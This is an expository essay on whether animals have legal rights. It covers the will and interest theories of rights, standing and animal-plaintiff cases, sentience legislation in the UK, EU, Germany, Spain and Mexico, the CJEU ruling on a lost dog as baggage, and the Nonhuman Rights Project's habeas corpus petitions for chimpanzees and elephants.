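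Babies can't control anyone's duties either, which is a problem for the will theory. Hart accepted in 1955 that his view should make people reluctant to speak of babies' rights, but most people think a law against beating babies gives babies a right. A will theorist could reply that a guardian controls the duty for the baby, but then a legislature could appoint a guardian for the dog too. The theory also has trouble with rights that nobody may give up, such as the right not to be a slave, because it implies that a holder who can't release anyone from the duty has no right.

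On the interest theory, a right exists where the law imposes a duty in order to protect someone's interest. The argument for the dog's right is short:

1. The dog has an interest in not being beaten, because beating hurts it.
2. The law imposes a duty not to beat the dog.
3. The law imposes this duty for the dog's own sake.
4. So the dog has a right against being beaten.

Only the third step, whether the law protects animals for their own sake, is controversial. On the traditional view, the old Italian cruelty article protected people's sense of pity. The dog benefited only incidentally, as a shopkeeper does from a law that makes his neighbours clear the snow. Under the new heading, "crimes against animals", the dog would have a right. Stucki (2020) argues in *Towards a Theory of Legal Animal Rights* that most modern welfare statutes pass this step, since it is hard to make sense of them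 in any other way.

Matthew Kramer, a legal philosopher at Cambridge, devised a further test to keep the interest theory from implying that everyone who happens to gain from a duty holds a right. Under this test, which Kurki (2018) calls "Bentham's test" in *Rights, Harming and Wronging*, a party holds the right only if a breach of the duty would typically be bad for that party. A dog easily passes the test for the duty not to beat it, because any breach involves beating the dog, which is bad for it.

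Kramer also answered the common objection that animals can't have rights because they can't have duties. A right does require a duty, but the duty belongs to somebody else. If a dog has a right not to be beaten, people have a duty not to beat it, and this implies nothing about what the dog must do. Babies, for example, have rights but no duties. Someone might still argue that rights *should* go only to those who can have duties in return, but that is a moral claim about who deserves rights. Anyone who makes it has to defend it separately and explain why babies have rights.

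Hart also objected that if the dog's right is just the man's duty restated, talking about rights adds nothing. Stucki replies that the dog's interest comes first and is the reason for the duty. That seems correct, but it doesn't show that courts have accepted the right. In 2014 the Supreme Court of India did infer rights for animals from the duties in the country's cruelty statute. Courts elsewhere have rarely followed, and Stucki concedes that until they do, such rights remain mostly theoretical.

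The interest theory deals better with babies and with the purpose of modern cruelty laws. But it also counts very limited protections as rights, even for animals that may legally be killed. European Union law requires slaughterhouses to stun most animals before killing them, so under this theory a pig has a right to be stunned. Swiss law requires people who kill chicks to use a fast method, such as gas, and not to stack the chicks on top of each other, so the chicks have a right not to be stacked.

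### Simple and fundamental rights

Stucki calls rights like the chick's "simple" rights and contrasts them with "fundamental" rights, which resemble human rights. A fundamental right must protect a basic interest, such as an interest in life, liberty or freedom from torture, and it must be hard to override.

A legal right can be weak because it protects only a minor interest or because it is easily overridden. A chick's right not to be stacked may be absolute, but it protects a minor interest of an animal that people can lawfully kill. The right not to suffer unnecessarily protects a basic interest, but almost any human purpose can override it, including the wish for cheaper meat.

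Human rights can be overridden too, but only for a weighty reason, not for a minor benefit to other people. The police may lock up a murderer, for example, despite his right to liberty. A fundamental right for animals would work similarly. A court would still ask the three questions from *Ford v. Wiley* about purpose, necessity and proportion, but it would be much stricter about purpose, which the Victorian judges barely examined. Stucki accepts that such rights might rule out nearly everything the animal industries now do, and that they are hardly feasible politically at present.

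### Whether a thing can have rights

The traditional division between legal persons and legal things fits badly with the interest theory of rights. If a dog has even a simple right, the division makes it a legal person, even though its owner can sell it.

Visa Kurki, a legal philosopher at the University of Helsinki, avoids this result by giving up the traditional definition of a person. He treats legal personhood as a bundle of legal positions that usually go together, such as protection of life and liberty, the ability to own property and sue, and freedom from being owned. An entity can have a few of these without being a person, so a dog can hold a right and still legally be a thing.

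Kurki, in *Legal Personhood* (2023), also distinguishes active from passive legal persons. A sane adult is an active person, who runs her own affairs and is responsible for what she does. A baby is a passive person, since others administer its rights and nobody holds it responsible. If animals ever became legal persons, they would presumably be passive ones. On this account, what matters is how much of the bundle that makes up legal personhood an animal has. A dog has some protection against cruelty, but it can't sue, and it has an owner.

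### Suing over an animal

A court won't hear even a strong claim from someone without standing. In an American federal court, a plaintiff must show that she has suffered an injury of her own, that the defendant's conduct caused it and that a ruling in her favour would probably remedy it. Wanting the government to obey the law is not enough. Someone who is upset by a newspaper story about a chimpanzee's suffering therefore can't sue over it.

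Marc Jurnove got around this by visiting the Long Island Game Farm Park and Zoo at least nine times between May 1995 and June 1996. He saw a chimpanzee named Barney kept out of sight and hearing of other primates, and squirrel monkeys housed next to adult bears. Jurnove complained to the USDA and sent photographs. Its inspectors came four times and found the zoo largely in compliance. In 1985, Congress had told the department to set minimum requirements for an environment that promotes primates' psychological well-being. Jurnove argued that the department had failed to do this because it let zoos write their own plans.

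In *Animal Legal Defense Fund, Inc. v. Glickman* (1998), the full D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that Jurnove had standing. He enjoyed watching animals in humane conditions, and the sight of these animals had spoiled that for him, which the court counted as an aesthetic injury. *Court Gives Activist Standing to Sue on Behalf of Apes*, a report by the interest group NAIA, gives the vote as seven to four. Its title is wrong on an important point, because Jurnove sued on his own behalf over his spoiled visits. The loneliness of Barney, one of the animals, mattered legally because it upset Jurnove.

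The ruling helped other plaintiffs, such as Kristine Gausz, who sued over the exclusion of rats, mice and birds from the Animal Welfare Act's protection. A later decision, posted on the Animal Legal & Historical Center's website, relied on the ruling to reject a challenge to her standing. But Jurnove lost on the merits in *Animal Legal Defense Fund, Inc. v. Glickman* (2000), where the D.C. Circuit upheld the department's rules partly because they set some firm requirements, such as minimum cage sizes.

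Because the injury has to be a human's, a case about the treatment of animals can depend on a person's feelings about them. Tom Rider, who had worked with circus elephants, said he left his job because of the handlers' bullhooks and chains. He said he wanted to see the elephants again but that it would hurt him to see them mistreated. The D.C. Circuit had earlier found these allegations sufficient to let his lawsuit proceed (D.C. Circuit, 2011). Rider lost after a trial because the judge did not believe that he was attached to the elephants, so the court never had to decide whether the chains were unlawful.

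### Animals as plaintiffs

Some lawyers have tried to avoid the problem by naming the animals as plaintiffs. In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a lawyer sued in the name of all the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises over the US Navy's use of low-frequency sonar. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found nothing in the Constitution to stop Congress from letting animals sue, since companies and even ships can. But the suit failed because Congress had not done so in the environmental statutes at issue.

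*Naruto v. Slater* (2018) concerned Naruto, a crested macaque in Indonesia who took photographs of himself with David Slater's unattended camera. PETA sued Slater for infringing the monkey's copyright, claiming to be Naruto's "next friend", someone who sues for a person unable to do so himself. The Ninth Circuit doubted that PETA qualified, since it had no closer relationship with Naruto than with any other animal. The majority nevertheless accepted that Naruto had constitutional standing, because it was bound by the court's earlier decision in the whale case, *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004). It then ruled against him because the Copyright Act does not authorise animals to sue.

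A horse named Justice had a much more sympathetic case. When his owner, Gwendolyn Vercher, gave him up in 2017, he was 300 pounds underweight and had frostbite that will probably require a partial amputation of his penis. She pleaded guilty to neglect and agreed to pay for his care up to July 6 of that year, but his later care will also be expensive. Kim Mosiman, who ran the rescue group that took him in, sued Vercher in the horse's name for the costs of that later care and for his pain. The claim was for at least $100,000, according to The Chronicle's *Can a horse sue for damages*. Under the ordinary rules of property, Vercher had damaged only her own horse, so nobody else had a claim for what he suffered.

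The trial judge dismissed the case, and the Oregon Court of Appeals affirmed in *Justice v. Vercher* (2022), holding that only human beings and entities created by legislation can sue under Oregon common law. Mosiman had argued that the neglect statute gives the horse a right to minimum care. The court answered that the statute gives the horse no rights and only limits what owners may do with a special kind of property. The Oregon Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

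This answer is weak as an account of rights, because every duty limits what somebody may do. A law against punching people limits what a person may do, but it also gives other people a right not to be punched. The judges acknowledged that the legislature meant to protect animals from needless suffering, and on the interest theory that purpose creates the right.

The judges had a better argument about who would speak for the horse. Oregon has no procedure for appointing an animal's guardian, and they doubted that anyone can know what a horse wants from a lawsuit. They noted that someone had renamed the horse Justice; Vercher had called him Shadow. A judge in the monkey case had similarly warned that an animal plaintiff could become "a pawn to be manipulated on a chessboard larger than his own case". This worry is serious for Naruto, who had no obvious use for royalties, but less serious for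 a sick horse whose treatment somebody has to pay for. Courts already let a guardian sue for damages on behalf of a baby, even though the baby has no wish to sue.

The Oregon Court of Appeals left room for the legislature to let a person sue on an animal's behalf in specified situations.

### A monkey in a laboratory

People who disagree about whether animals "have rights" are often talking about different things. Suppose an American laboratory keeps a macaque in a restraint chair for fourteen hours a day. The monkey might have at least four things.

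1. *A duty that concerns it.* It has this. Under the rules that the D.C. Circuit upheld in 2000, a laboratory that restrains a monkey for more than twelve hours must normally let it move freely for at least one continuous hour a day.
2. *A duty owed to it.* This depends on the theory. On the interest theory, the laboratory owes the monkey its hour, because Congress wanted to promote primates' psychological well-being. On the will theory it does not, because the monkey can neither waive the hour nor demand it.
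3. *Someone who can sue for it.* In practice, it has nobody. The USDA can act against the laboratory, but courts generally won't review its decision not to. Jurnove could buy a ticket to see Barney, whereas the public can't walk into a laboratory. A technician who had grown fond of the monkey might show a personal injury, but the Animal Welfare Act doesn't let private citizens sue laboratories for violations.
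4. *A right that ordinary human benefit can't outweigh.* It does not have this. The laboratory may restrain the monkey continuously, without the free hour, if a research proposal requires it and the laboratory's own committee has approved the proposal. A hospital couldn't do this to a patient without her consent, however useful the results.

An animal can have legal protection that someone is able to enforce without having a right, and a right can exist without being enforceable. In 2016, South Africa's Constitutional Court confirmed that the country's main animal protection society may bring private prosecutions for cruelty. The ruling gives animals a willing enforcer without deciding whether they have rights. Stucki points out that some human rights to social and economic goods exist even though no one can enforce them in court.

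### Sunstein's proposal and the case for official control

In 2000, Cass Sunstein, an American law professor, proposed letting private people sue on an animal's behalf to stop violations of existing welfare laws. He thinks these laws already amount to "an incipient bill of rights for animals", as Stucki quotes him, and that the main problem is that only officials enforce them. Under his proposal, if the laboratory denied the macaque its hour, a representative could ask a court to order the laboratory to provide it.

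The proposal is modest in some ways, since it forbids nothing that is now legal and doesn't require anyone to settle whether a monkey is a person. Congress already lets private citizens sue people who violate the Endangered Species Act, which is how Rider's case about the elephants reached court. The proposal is also needed, because inspectors visit few farms and complaints rarely lead to prosecution.

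The objection to private suits is that prosecutors and regulators should decide which cases to bring. They answer to elected officials, can put scarce money into the worst cases and can apply one policy to a whole industry, while a private group answers to its donors. Farmers' organisations opposed the suit over Vercher's horse, Justice, for this reason. In the East Oregonian's *Animals lack the right to file lawsuits, Oregon Court of Appeals says* (2022), Mary Anne Cooper of the Oregon Farm Bureau said the "ultimate goal" of most such groups is "to stop the ownership of animals". Private suits could also hurt animals. Vercher gave up Justice voluntarily after a neighbour persuaded her to call a vet, but an owner who expected a claim for 100,000 dollars might hide a starving horse.

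These are good reasons to limit private suits, but they don't justify forbidding them all. The worry about frightened owners applies mainly to claims for damages, and much less to suits that seek only a court order, especially where the rule is as definite as an hour out of the chair. Vague standards are a harder case, because if any campaigner could ask any judge whether a common farming method causes unnecessary suffering, courts would be making policy for the whole industry one lawsuit at a time. A legislature could confine private suits to definite rules, or allow them only after the regulator has declined to act. It could also make people who bring baseless suits pay the other side's costs. The ABA Journal reports that the trial judge in Justice's case awarded Vercher $1,500 in attorney's fees.

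The more serious limitation of Sunstein's proposal is that a representative can enforce only the protection the law already gives. A lawyer for the macaque could win back its free hour if the laboratory had ignored the rule, but she would lose if the committee had approved continuous restraint.

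## What changes when a law declares animals sentient

When legislators declare animals sentient, they often claim to be improving the animals' legal protection. Some declarations require governments to consider animals' welfare when they make policy. Others change how a civil code classifies animals, and a few countries mention animals in their constitutions. None of the laws discussed here makes animals legal persons or stops people from owning them.

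### Article 13 and its British replacement

Under Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, in force since 2009, the EU and its member states must, "since animals are sentient beings, pay full regard to the welfare requirements of animals" when they make or carry out policy on agriculture, fisheries, transport, the internal market, research or space. They must also respect national laws and customs on religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage, which gives bullfighting some legal protection. The article doesn't specify how much weight animal welfare should get.

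Article 13 stopped applying to the United Kingdom when it left the EU. According to the *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) by Defra, the British environment department, ministers refused to copy the article into the 2018 withdrawal act and promised to find another way to recognise sentience. The result was the UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*, which has six sections and mainly sets up a committee.

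The Secretary of State appoints the members of the Animal Sentience Committee. They may examine almost any UK government policy, before or after it takes effect, and publish a report on whether the government has had "all due regard" to the ways the policy might harm the welfare of animals as sentient beings. They may also recommend changes. The Secretary of State must then lay a written response before Parliament within three months, not counting days when Parliament is away.

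The committee can compel only this response. It cannot block a policy, punish anyone or make a minister accept its advice. Its recommendations must respect the same customs that Article 13 protects, and Defra adds that animal welfare need not take precedence over other considerations. The Act is also weaker than Article 13 because Article 13 requires governments to pay full regard to welfare, whereas the Act only lets a committee ask whether they did. A minister who never thought about animals would not breach the Act as long as he answered the committee's report.

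Mike Radford, a specialist in animal welfare law, made a similar complaint about the bill. He saw a chance, but "no certainty", that ministers would have to account for their decisions. Jowitt (2022), in *Some Thoughts on the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*, was more hopeful and called the Act potentially far-reaching, but accepted that its impact was still uncertain.

The committee has since reported on subjects including dangerous dogs, online safety and a bill on renting. Sometimes it approves of what the government did. Its report on the law restricting glue traps for rodents found that the government had properly considered welfare, a finding that the UK government's *Government response to Animal Sentience Committee views on animals as sentient beings* noted with thanks. On 31 July 2026 ministers answered the committee's March report on restricting lead in ammunition, in the UK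 government's *Government response to the Animal Sentience Committee report* (2026).

### How octopuses and crabs came under the Act

The first version of the bill covered only vertebrates. Defra had commissioned a scientific review of two groups of invertebrates, cephalopod molluscs (such as octopuses and squid) and decapod crustaceans (such as crabs, lobsters and shrimps). Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, led the review. *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) drew on more than 300 studies.

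Scientists accept that other mammals are sentient largely because their brains resemble ours. That reasoning doesn't work for an octopus, whose ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago and whose brain has a very different structure. Simple reactions to injury are also weak evidence. A person who touches a hot stove pulls her hand away before she feels any pain, so an animal might pull away without feeling anything. The reviewers therefore looked for both suitable nerves and behaviour that a reflex could not easily explain. They used eight criteria and rated their confidence that each group of animals met each one.

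| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs | Lobsters and crayfish | Penaeid shrimps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptors that detect harmful stimuli | Very high | High | High | High |
| Brain regions that combine information from different senses | Very high | Very high | Very high | Low |
| Nerve pathways from the receptors to those regions | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Painkillers or the animal's own brain chemicals change its response to harm | High | Very high | Very high | Medium |
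| The animal weighs a threat against a reward | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Flexible protection of an injury, such as tending a wound | Very high | Very high | Low | Low |
| Learning to associate harm with something else, or new ways to avoid it | Very high | High | Medium | Low |
| The injured animal seeks out a painkiller | High | Very low | Very low | Very low |

An experiment by the biologist Robyn Crook shows how an animal can meet the last criterion. She injected octopuses with acid, then gave them a local anaesthetic in a chamber they had not previously preferred. They came to prefer it, while octopuses given a harmless injection did not. A reflex can make an octopus pull its arm away, but it would not make it return to the place where it got relief.

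Under the review's grading scheme, high or very high confidence that an animal meets at least seven criteria counts as very strong evidence of sentience, five as strong and three as substantial. Octopuses met seven, true crabs five, and lobsters and crayfish three. The reviewers admitted that the scheme is approximate and that no single criterion proves anything. In a foreword to the review, the Cambridge psychologist Nicola Clayton pointed out that learning by association might be possible without sentience, and wondered whether the two criteria about painkillers tend to be met together. If they do, meeting both is weaker evidence than meeting two independent criteria.

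Birch and colleagues had high confidence about only one criterion of sentience for penaeid shrimps, which people farm in huge numbers. They nevertheless recommended that the law treat all cephalopods and decapods as sentient. A low rating meant that scientists had done little good research, not that shrimps had failed a test. Birch and colleagues also argued that the law already covers every vertebrate based on studies of a few species, such as laboratory rats. Generalizing in this way is sensible under uncertainty, but it means that Parliament declared sentient some animals that scientists had barely studied.

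The review came out on 19 November 2021, and the House of Lords added both groups to the bill on 6 December. The reviewers had also recommended adding them to the Animal Welfare Act 2006, which makes cruelty a crime, but the government didn't do this. Crabs are therefore sentient animals under the 2022 Act but don't count as animals under the 2006 Act.

In February 2026, the Animal Sentience Committee complained to a committee of MPs about the differing definitions of "animal" in British law and sent them an opinion by two experts. Meredith and Hawkins (2026) compared the definitions in ten laws and found the differences scientifically unjustifiable. For example, researchers need a licence to perform a painful experiment on an octopus but not on a lobster. The Veterinary Surgeons Act excludes fish, so people with no veterinary training may diagnose and treat them. Meredith and Hawkins want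 Parliament to use the 2022 Act's definition in all of these laws. The government did not have to answer their opinion because it was not a formal report under that Act. Crustacean Compassion, which campaigns to include crabs and octopuses in the 2006 Act, uses the slogan "recognition isn't protection" in *Join the #PodSquad*.

### Codes under which animals are not things

Several European countries have put their declarations in the civil code, which contains the ordinary rules on property, contracts and damages. Since 1990, section 90a of the German code has provided that animals are not things and that special laws protect them. But it also applies the rules on things to animals, with suitable adjustments, unless the law provides otherwise. A German farmer can therefore still buy a cow, use her as security for a loan and sell her for slaughter.

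Article 515-14 of the French civil code, adopted in 2015, describes animals as sentient living beings but applies the rules on goods to them, subject to the laws that protect them. Spain went a little further in 2021. Article 333 bis of its civil code applies the rules on goods and things only so far as they are compatible with the animal's nature or with the laws protecting it. In principle, a Spanish judge must therefore consider whether a property rule suits an animal before applying it, while a French judge applies the rule unless a protective law prevents it.

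The more specific clauses that came with these declarations have clearer effects. In the earlier example, a careless driver hits a dog worth 600 dollars and the vet's bill is 5,000. Under another provision of Germany's 1990 reform, the cost of treating an injured animal isn't disproportionate merely because it far exceeds the animal's value, so a German court could make the driver pay most or all of the bill. Spain's reform likewise allows reasonable treatment costs to be recovered even when they exceed the animal's value. It also lets the owner and the people living with the dog claim for their distress if it dies or suffers serious lasting harm.

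But California's courts reached much the same result on vets' bills while still treating dogs as ordinary property. A legislature can change what a driver owes without declaring animals sentient, and such a declaration may not change it on its own.

### Animals in the constitution

Germany made animal protection a constitutional duty of the state in 2002 because constitutional rights kept overriding ordinary welfare law. The constitution protects freedom of religion, research and art. Before 2002 it let the federal parliament pass laws on animal protection, but it did not require the state to protect animals. In January 2002 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled for a Muslim butcher who wanted permission to slaughter animals without stunning them. That summer parliament added the words "and the animals" to article 20a, which already required the state to protect the natural foundations of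 life. The article binds legislators, officials and judges, but it does not give animals rights or give citizens a right to sue on their behalf.

In 2006 the Federal Administrative Court held that the butcher could still get his exemption despite the amendment, because protecting animals in the constitution did not mean that their welfare always outweighed religious freedom. In 2010 the Constitutional Court struck down rules that allowed farmers to keep hens in cages for small groups. The ministry had consulted its animal welfare advisers only after it had decided on the rules, which the court considered a violation of article 20a. The victory was procedural, since the ministry could have adopted the same rules after properly considering the advice, but the British committee cannot make a court throw out a policy even on those grounds.

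The clause may have mattered most in the 2019 case about male chicks. The law already required a reasonable ground for killing an animal. The Federal Administrative Court interpreted that requirement in light of the 2002 amendment and decided that the hatcheries' savings were not a sufficient ground for killing the chicks.

Mexico amended its constitution in December 2024. Article 4 now forbids the mistreatment of animals and requires the state to guarantee their protection, proper treatment, conservation and care. Other changes added animal protection to school curricula and let the federal Congress legislate on it for the whole country. The ban on mistreatment sounds stronger than the German clause, but ordinary laws set the terms of the state's duty to protect animals. The reform told Congress to pass a general law within 180 days, and its effect will depend largely on whether that law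 treats normal farming as mistreatment.

Neither constitution calls animals sentient, although Mexico City's does. The German clause has still affected more decisions than many explicit declarations of sentience, because German courts can review whether laws and regulations comply with it.

### The dog that travelled as baggage

On 22 October 2019 a woman flew with her mother from Buenos Aires to Barcelona on the Spanish airline Iberia. Their dog, Mona, was too big for the cabin and had to travel in the hold. Mona got out of her carrier on the way to the plane, ran off and was never found. Her owner claimed 5,000 euros for her own distress. Iberia admitted liability, but only up to the limit for lost baggage, then about 1,400 euros, in the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel.

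The Madrid court hearing the claim doubted that this limit should apply, because EU and Spanish law both recognised Mona as sentient and losing her was not like losing a suitcase. It asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether "baggage" excludes pets. In *Asunto C-218/24* (2025), the Court answered that it does not.

1. The Convention doesn't define "baggage", and the word must mean the same throughout the EU. Spain's civil code therefore cannot settle the question.
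2. "Baggage" ordinarily refers to objects that a person takes on a journey, but this alone does not exclude pets.
3. The Convention covers only persons, baggage and cargo. Persons are passengers, and a pet is not a passenger. It therefore counts as baggage.
4. This fits the Convention's purpose. Airlines must pay for lost baggage even if they were not at fault, and in return their liability has a limit, which includes any compensation for distress.
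5. Article 13 makes animal welfare an objective of the EU, but it does not forbid carrying animals as baggage if the airline pays full regard to their welfare during the journey.

The conclusion depends on the third step. The treaty has no category for a living creature that is neither a person nor a thing, so the Court chose the existing category that fit least badly. Some scholars want the law to create a separate category for such creatures.

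In *Sentient Companions Classified As Baggage* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Marine Lercier, a doctoral researcher in animal law, criticises the decision. She argues that if "baggage" ordinarily means objects, a sentient animal is not baggage, and national courts should decide what its loss is worth. She also objects to the Court's worry that large claims could paralyse airlines, because that might justify limiting what an airline pays for baggage but is not a reason to classify a dog as baggage. She is right, and the Court had no evidence that paying for lost dogs would ruin an airline.

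Under her alternative, however, an owner whose dog fell outside the treaty might lose automatic liability and have to prove that the airline was careless. *Pets as baggage in air travel* (2025), a blog post on the case, similarly notes that baggage status can help owners get any compensation at all.

The Court also noted that Mona's owner could have raised the limit by making a special declaration at check-in and perhaps paying extra, if Iberia agreed. The Madrid court thought such a declaration could cover only an animal's material value. The Spanish version of the treaty does refer to the "value" of delivery, but the English version, which the Court's press release *Air carrier liability* (2025) follows, refers to the passenger's "interest" in delivery, which could plausibly include affection. Few passengers know they can make this declaration, though, and the airline can refuse it.

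Even a complete victory for the owner would have done little for Mona. The claim was for the owner's grief, so even an unlimited award would have gone to the owner, as in the American cases about injured dogs. Mona's sentience could have mattered more directly in a case about how the airline secured her carrier, where the Court said welfare rules do apply.

### Whether the declarations have changed outcomes

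One way to test a declaration's effect is to compare judgments from before and after it. European cases about dead or injured pets allow a rough comparison. Lercier lists many of them in A-LAW's *‘More Than Baggage’* to show that European courts take the loss of an animal seriously. They do, but the dates of the cases make it hard to attribute this to the declarations.

France's highest court accepted damages for an owner's distress in a 1962 case about a horse named Lunus, fifty-three years before France declared animals sentient. Before Spain's reform, a court in Valencia awarded such damages for a dog's death in 2009, and one in Valladolid ordered shared custody of a dog in 2019. Italian courts in Pavia and Venice compensated owners in 2016 and 2020 without any declaration in the civil code. The clearest exception is Portugal, whose 2017 reform expressly provided for damages when a companion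 animal dies. The Lisbon Court of Appeal upheld such an award in 2021. Even there, the specific rule on damages probably mattered more than the general statement about sentience.

These cases support the view that declarations are largely symbolic, recording a change in attitudes that judges had already begun to act on. British law on animal experiments also supports this view, because it began protecting the common octopus in 1993, almost thirty years before Parliament called octopuses sentient.

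The best evidence on the other side comes from cases about vague rules, which judges and officials have to interpret. One is the German chick case. In another, in December 2020, the Court of Justice upheld a Flemish law that required stunning even for religious slaughter. Jewish and Muslim organisations had argued that the law violated their religious freedom, but the Court relied partly on Article 13 in finding that the region could give more weight to animal welfare. Article 13 supported a legislature that had already chosen to protect animals, whereas Mona's owner needed it to override a fixed limit in an international treaty, which a duty to pay regard to animal welfare is less likely to do.

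The British treatment of lobsters may be a further example. English regulations from 2015 already required people to kill animals without avoidable pain, but cooks kept boiling lobsters alive. In December 2025 the government's welfare strategy for England called live boiling "not an acceptable killing method", according to Plant Based News' *Will The UK Finally Ban Boiling Crabs Alive For Food?* The Welsh Government has since taken the same position after pressure from the Animal Law Foundation. Neve's *Welsh Government considers legislation to prevent lobsters being boiled alive* reports that campaigners had thought it unclear whether the Welsh regulations covered lobsters before the law recognised them as sentient in 2022.

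If that account is right, the Sentience Act changed the meaning of a rule it does not mention. But the scientific review might have persuaded officials without the Act, and neither government has yet banned the practice outright. England has promised guidance on acceptable methods, and Wales is waiting for expert advice on how the industry catches and handles lobsters.

The effect on later EU legislation has been disappointing so far. In 2021 the European Commission promised to propose phasing out cages for farm animals, after more than a million citizens had petitioned for it. Lercier notes that the Commission's wider overhaul of welfare law shrank to two proposals, one on transport and one on dogs and cats. The Commission left the promised cage proposal out of its 2026 work programme.

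## How habeas corpus petitions for chimpanzees and elephants have fared

Habeas corpus is a court order that requires whoever is holding a prisoner to justify the detention. Since 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP), an American organisation, has tried to use it to free chimpanzees and elephants. A successful petition would give an elephant a right to liberty that a zoo had to respect, whereas a zoo can keep an elephant that a legislature has declared sentient. No American court has granted such a petition. A few courts abroad have gone further, though usually not through habeas corpus.

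### How the writ works

*Habeas corpus* is Latin for "you should have the body", because the writ, a court order, traditionally required a jailer to bring his prisoner to court. The procedure differs from place to place. In New York, where the Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP) filed its first cases, it has four steps.

1. *Petition.* The prisoner, or someone acting for him, tells a judge that another person is detaining him illegally.
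2. *Order.* If the petition seems to deserve an answer, the judge issues the writ. If nobody needs to see the prisoner in court, the judge can sign an order to show cause instead, which tells the jailer to explain why the prisoner should not go free.
3. *Justification.* The jailer answers in a document called the return, which states his legal authority for the detention. A prison warden might point to a sentence from a criminal court. The petitioner can dispute both the facts and the law.
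4. *Release.* If the justification is inadequate, the judge orders the jailer to let the prisoner go.

Habeas corpus suited the NhRP. The writ applies to private jailers as well as to the state, so the group could seek one against a man who kept a chimpanzee in a shed. A stranger can bring the petition. In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Stanley*, Jaffe (2015) let the NhRP petition for two chimpanzees with whom it had no earlier relationship, whereas the federal judges in the case of Naruto the macaque doubted that PETA could represent an animal it barely knew. Losing one petition doesn't automatically bar another, so the NhRP could try again before a different judge. New York also makes judges who refuse to issue a valid writ pay the prisoner 1,000 dollars.

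### Somerset v. Stewart

The most famous use of habeas corpus freed James Somerset, a man whom Charles Stewart claimed to own. Stewart had bought him in Virginia and taken him to England, where Somerset ran away. Stewart had him seized and put on a ship to Jamaica for sale. Three people petitioned on Somerset's behalf, and Lord Mansfield, England's chief justice, ordered the ship's captain to bring him to court.

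In *Somerset v. Stewart* (1772), the captain holding Somerset answered the writ of habeas corpus by stating that Somerset was a slave who had left his master and refused to serve him. Lord Mansfield held that this did not justify detaining him. He called slavery "so odious" that only positive law, meaning a rule expressly laid down by some authority, could support it. Nobody could show him an English rule that let a master ship a man abroad for sale, so he freed Somerset.

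Judge Rowan Wilson retold the story of Somerset's case in his dissent in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (DiFiore, 2022), which concerned an elephant named Happy. Wilson admitted that Mansfield had decided very little, since the ruling concerned only the adequacy of the captain's return and freed one man. Slavery remained legal in Britain's colonies for another sixty years. But Mansfield had not waited for Parliament to act, and he had let Somerset use the writ even though colonial law treated him as property. Steven Wise, the lawyer who founded the Nonhuman Rights Project, wrote a book about Somerset's case and used the case as a model.

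Wilson also relied on a New York case. In 1852 Juliet Lemmon stopped in New York on her way from Virginia to Texas with eight slaves. Louis Napoleon, a free Black New Yorker, petitioned on their behalf, and a judge set them free. The state's highest court upheld the decision in 1860. This precedent is of limited use to elephants, because a New York statute already freed slaves whose owners brought them into the state, and elephants have no such statute. Somerset and Lemmon's slaves were also human beings, whereas the NhRP needs a court to extend the writ to another species.

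### What the NhRP asks for

The NhRP brings its cases in state courts and relies on the common law, the rules judges develop through their decisions. If the right to habeas corpus comes from the common law, judges can extend it without legislation. New York courts have long held that the legislature cannot narrow the writ. The group filed its first petitions there in December 2013, after learning that three of the seven chimpanzees it knew of in the state had recently died.

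The NhRP has petitioned only for chimpanzees and elephants, whose mental abilities scientists have studied closely. It supports each petition with affidavits, or sworn statements, from experts. Chimpanzee experts told Jaffe that chimpanzees share almost 99 percent of their DNA with humans, recognise themselves in mirrors and can learn some sign language. Elephant experts described elephants' long memories, empathy and ability to solve problems. Both groups concluded that the animals are autonomous, which the elephant experts explained as directing their behaviour by some internal thought process and not just reacting by reflex. Few people would lose money if the NhRP won for these species alone, though judges have doubted that the right would remain limited to them.

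The petitions claim a right to bodily liberty rather than to better treatment. In the first New York cases, the NhRP did not accuse the owners of cruelty or of breaking any welfare law, and it said it was not seeking better conditions. It objected to their keeping chimpanzees at all, whereas a complaint about conditions would have accepted their right to do so. But a habeas corpus petitioner has to show that the detention is illegal, and the NhRP had conceded that it broke no existing statute. The cases therefore depended on persuading a court to recognise a new right.

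Because a chimpanzee can't safely be set free in a town, the Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP) asks courts to transfer it to a sanctuary. Some courts have denied petitions because they sought a transfer, since habeas corpus in New York normally requires immediate release and a sanctuary would still confine the animal.

An elephant's transfer to another custodian is not in itself a good reason to refuse the writ, because courts already use habeas corpus to move people who are unable to live alone. They have long used it to settle who should have custody of a child, and a judge who takes a child from an abusive father gives her to another adult. In 1981 a New York judge accepted it as a way for a woman to get her incapacitated husband back from his daughter.

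### The American cases

The table lists the main American cases by the date of the latest decision or hearing.

| Animals | Court and date | Vote | Immediate ground or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tommy, a chimpanzee | New York Appellate Division, Third Department, December 2014 | Unanimous | He cannot bear legal duties, so he is not a person |
| Kiko, a chimpanzee | New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department, January 2015 | Unanimous | The petition sought a transfer, not release |
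| Hercules and Leo, chimpanzees | New York County Supreme Court, July 2015 | One judge | The ruling on Tommy bound the judge |
| Tommy and Kiko again | New York Appellate Division, First Department, June 2017 | Unanimous | Nothing relevant had changed, and chimpanzees are not persons |
| Happy, an elephant | New York Court of Appeals, June 2022 | 5–2 | The writ protects only human beings |
| Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo, elephants | Colorado Supreme Court, January 2025 | 6–0 | The state's habeas corpus statute covers only persons |
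| Billy and Tina, elephants | Los Angeles County Superior Court, on a 2025 petition | One judge | The remedy is only for humans |
| Five elephants at the Pittsburgh Zoo | Allegheny County Court of Common Pleas, February 2026 | One judge | Dismissed; the NhRP said it would appeal |
| Chimpanzees at the DeYoung Family Zoo | Michigan Supreme Court, July 2026 | One dissent | The court declined to review the case |
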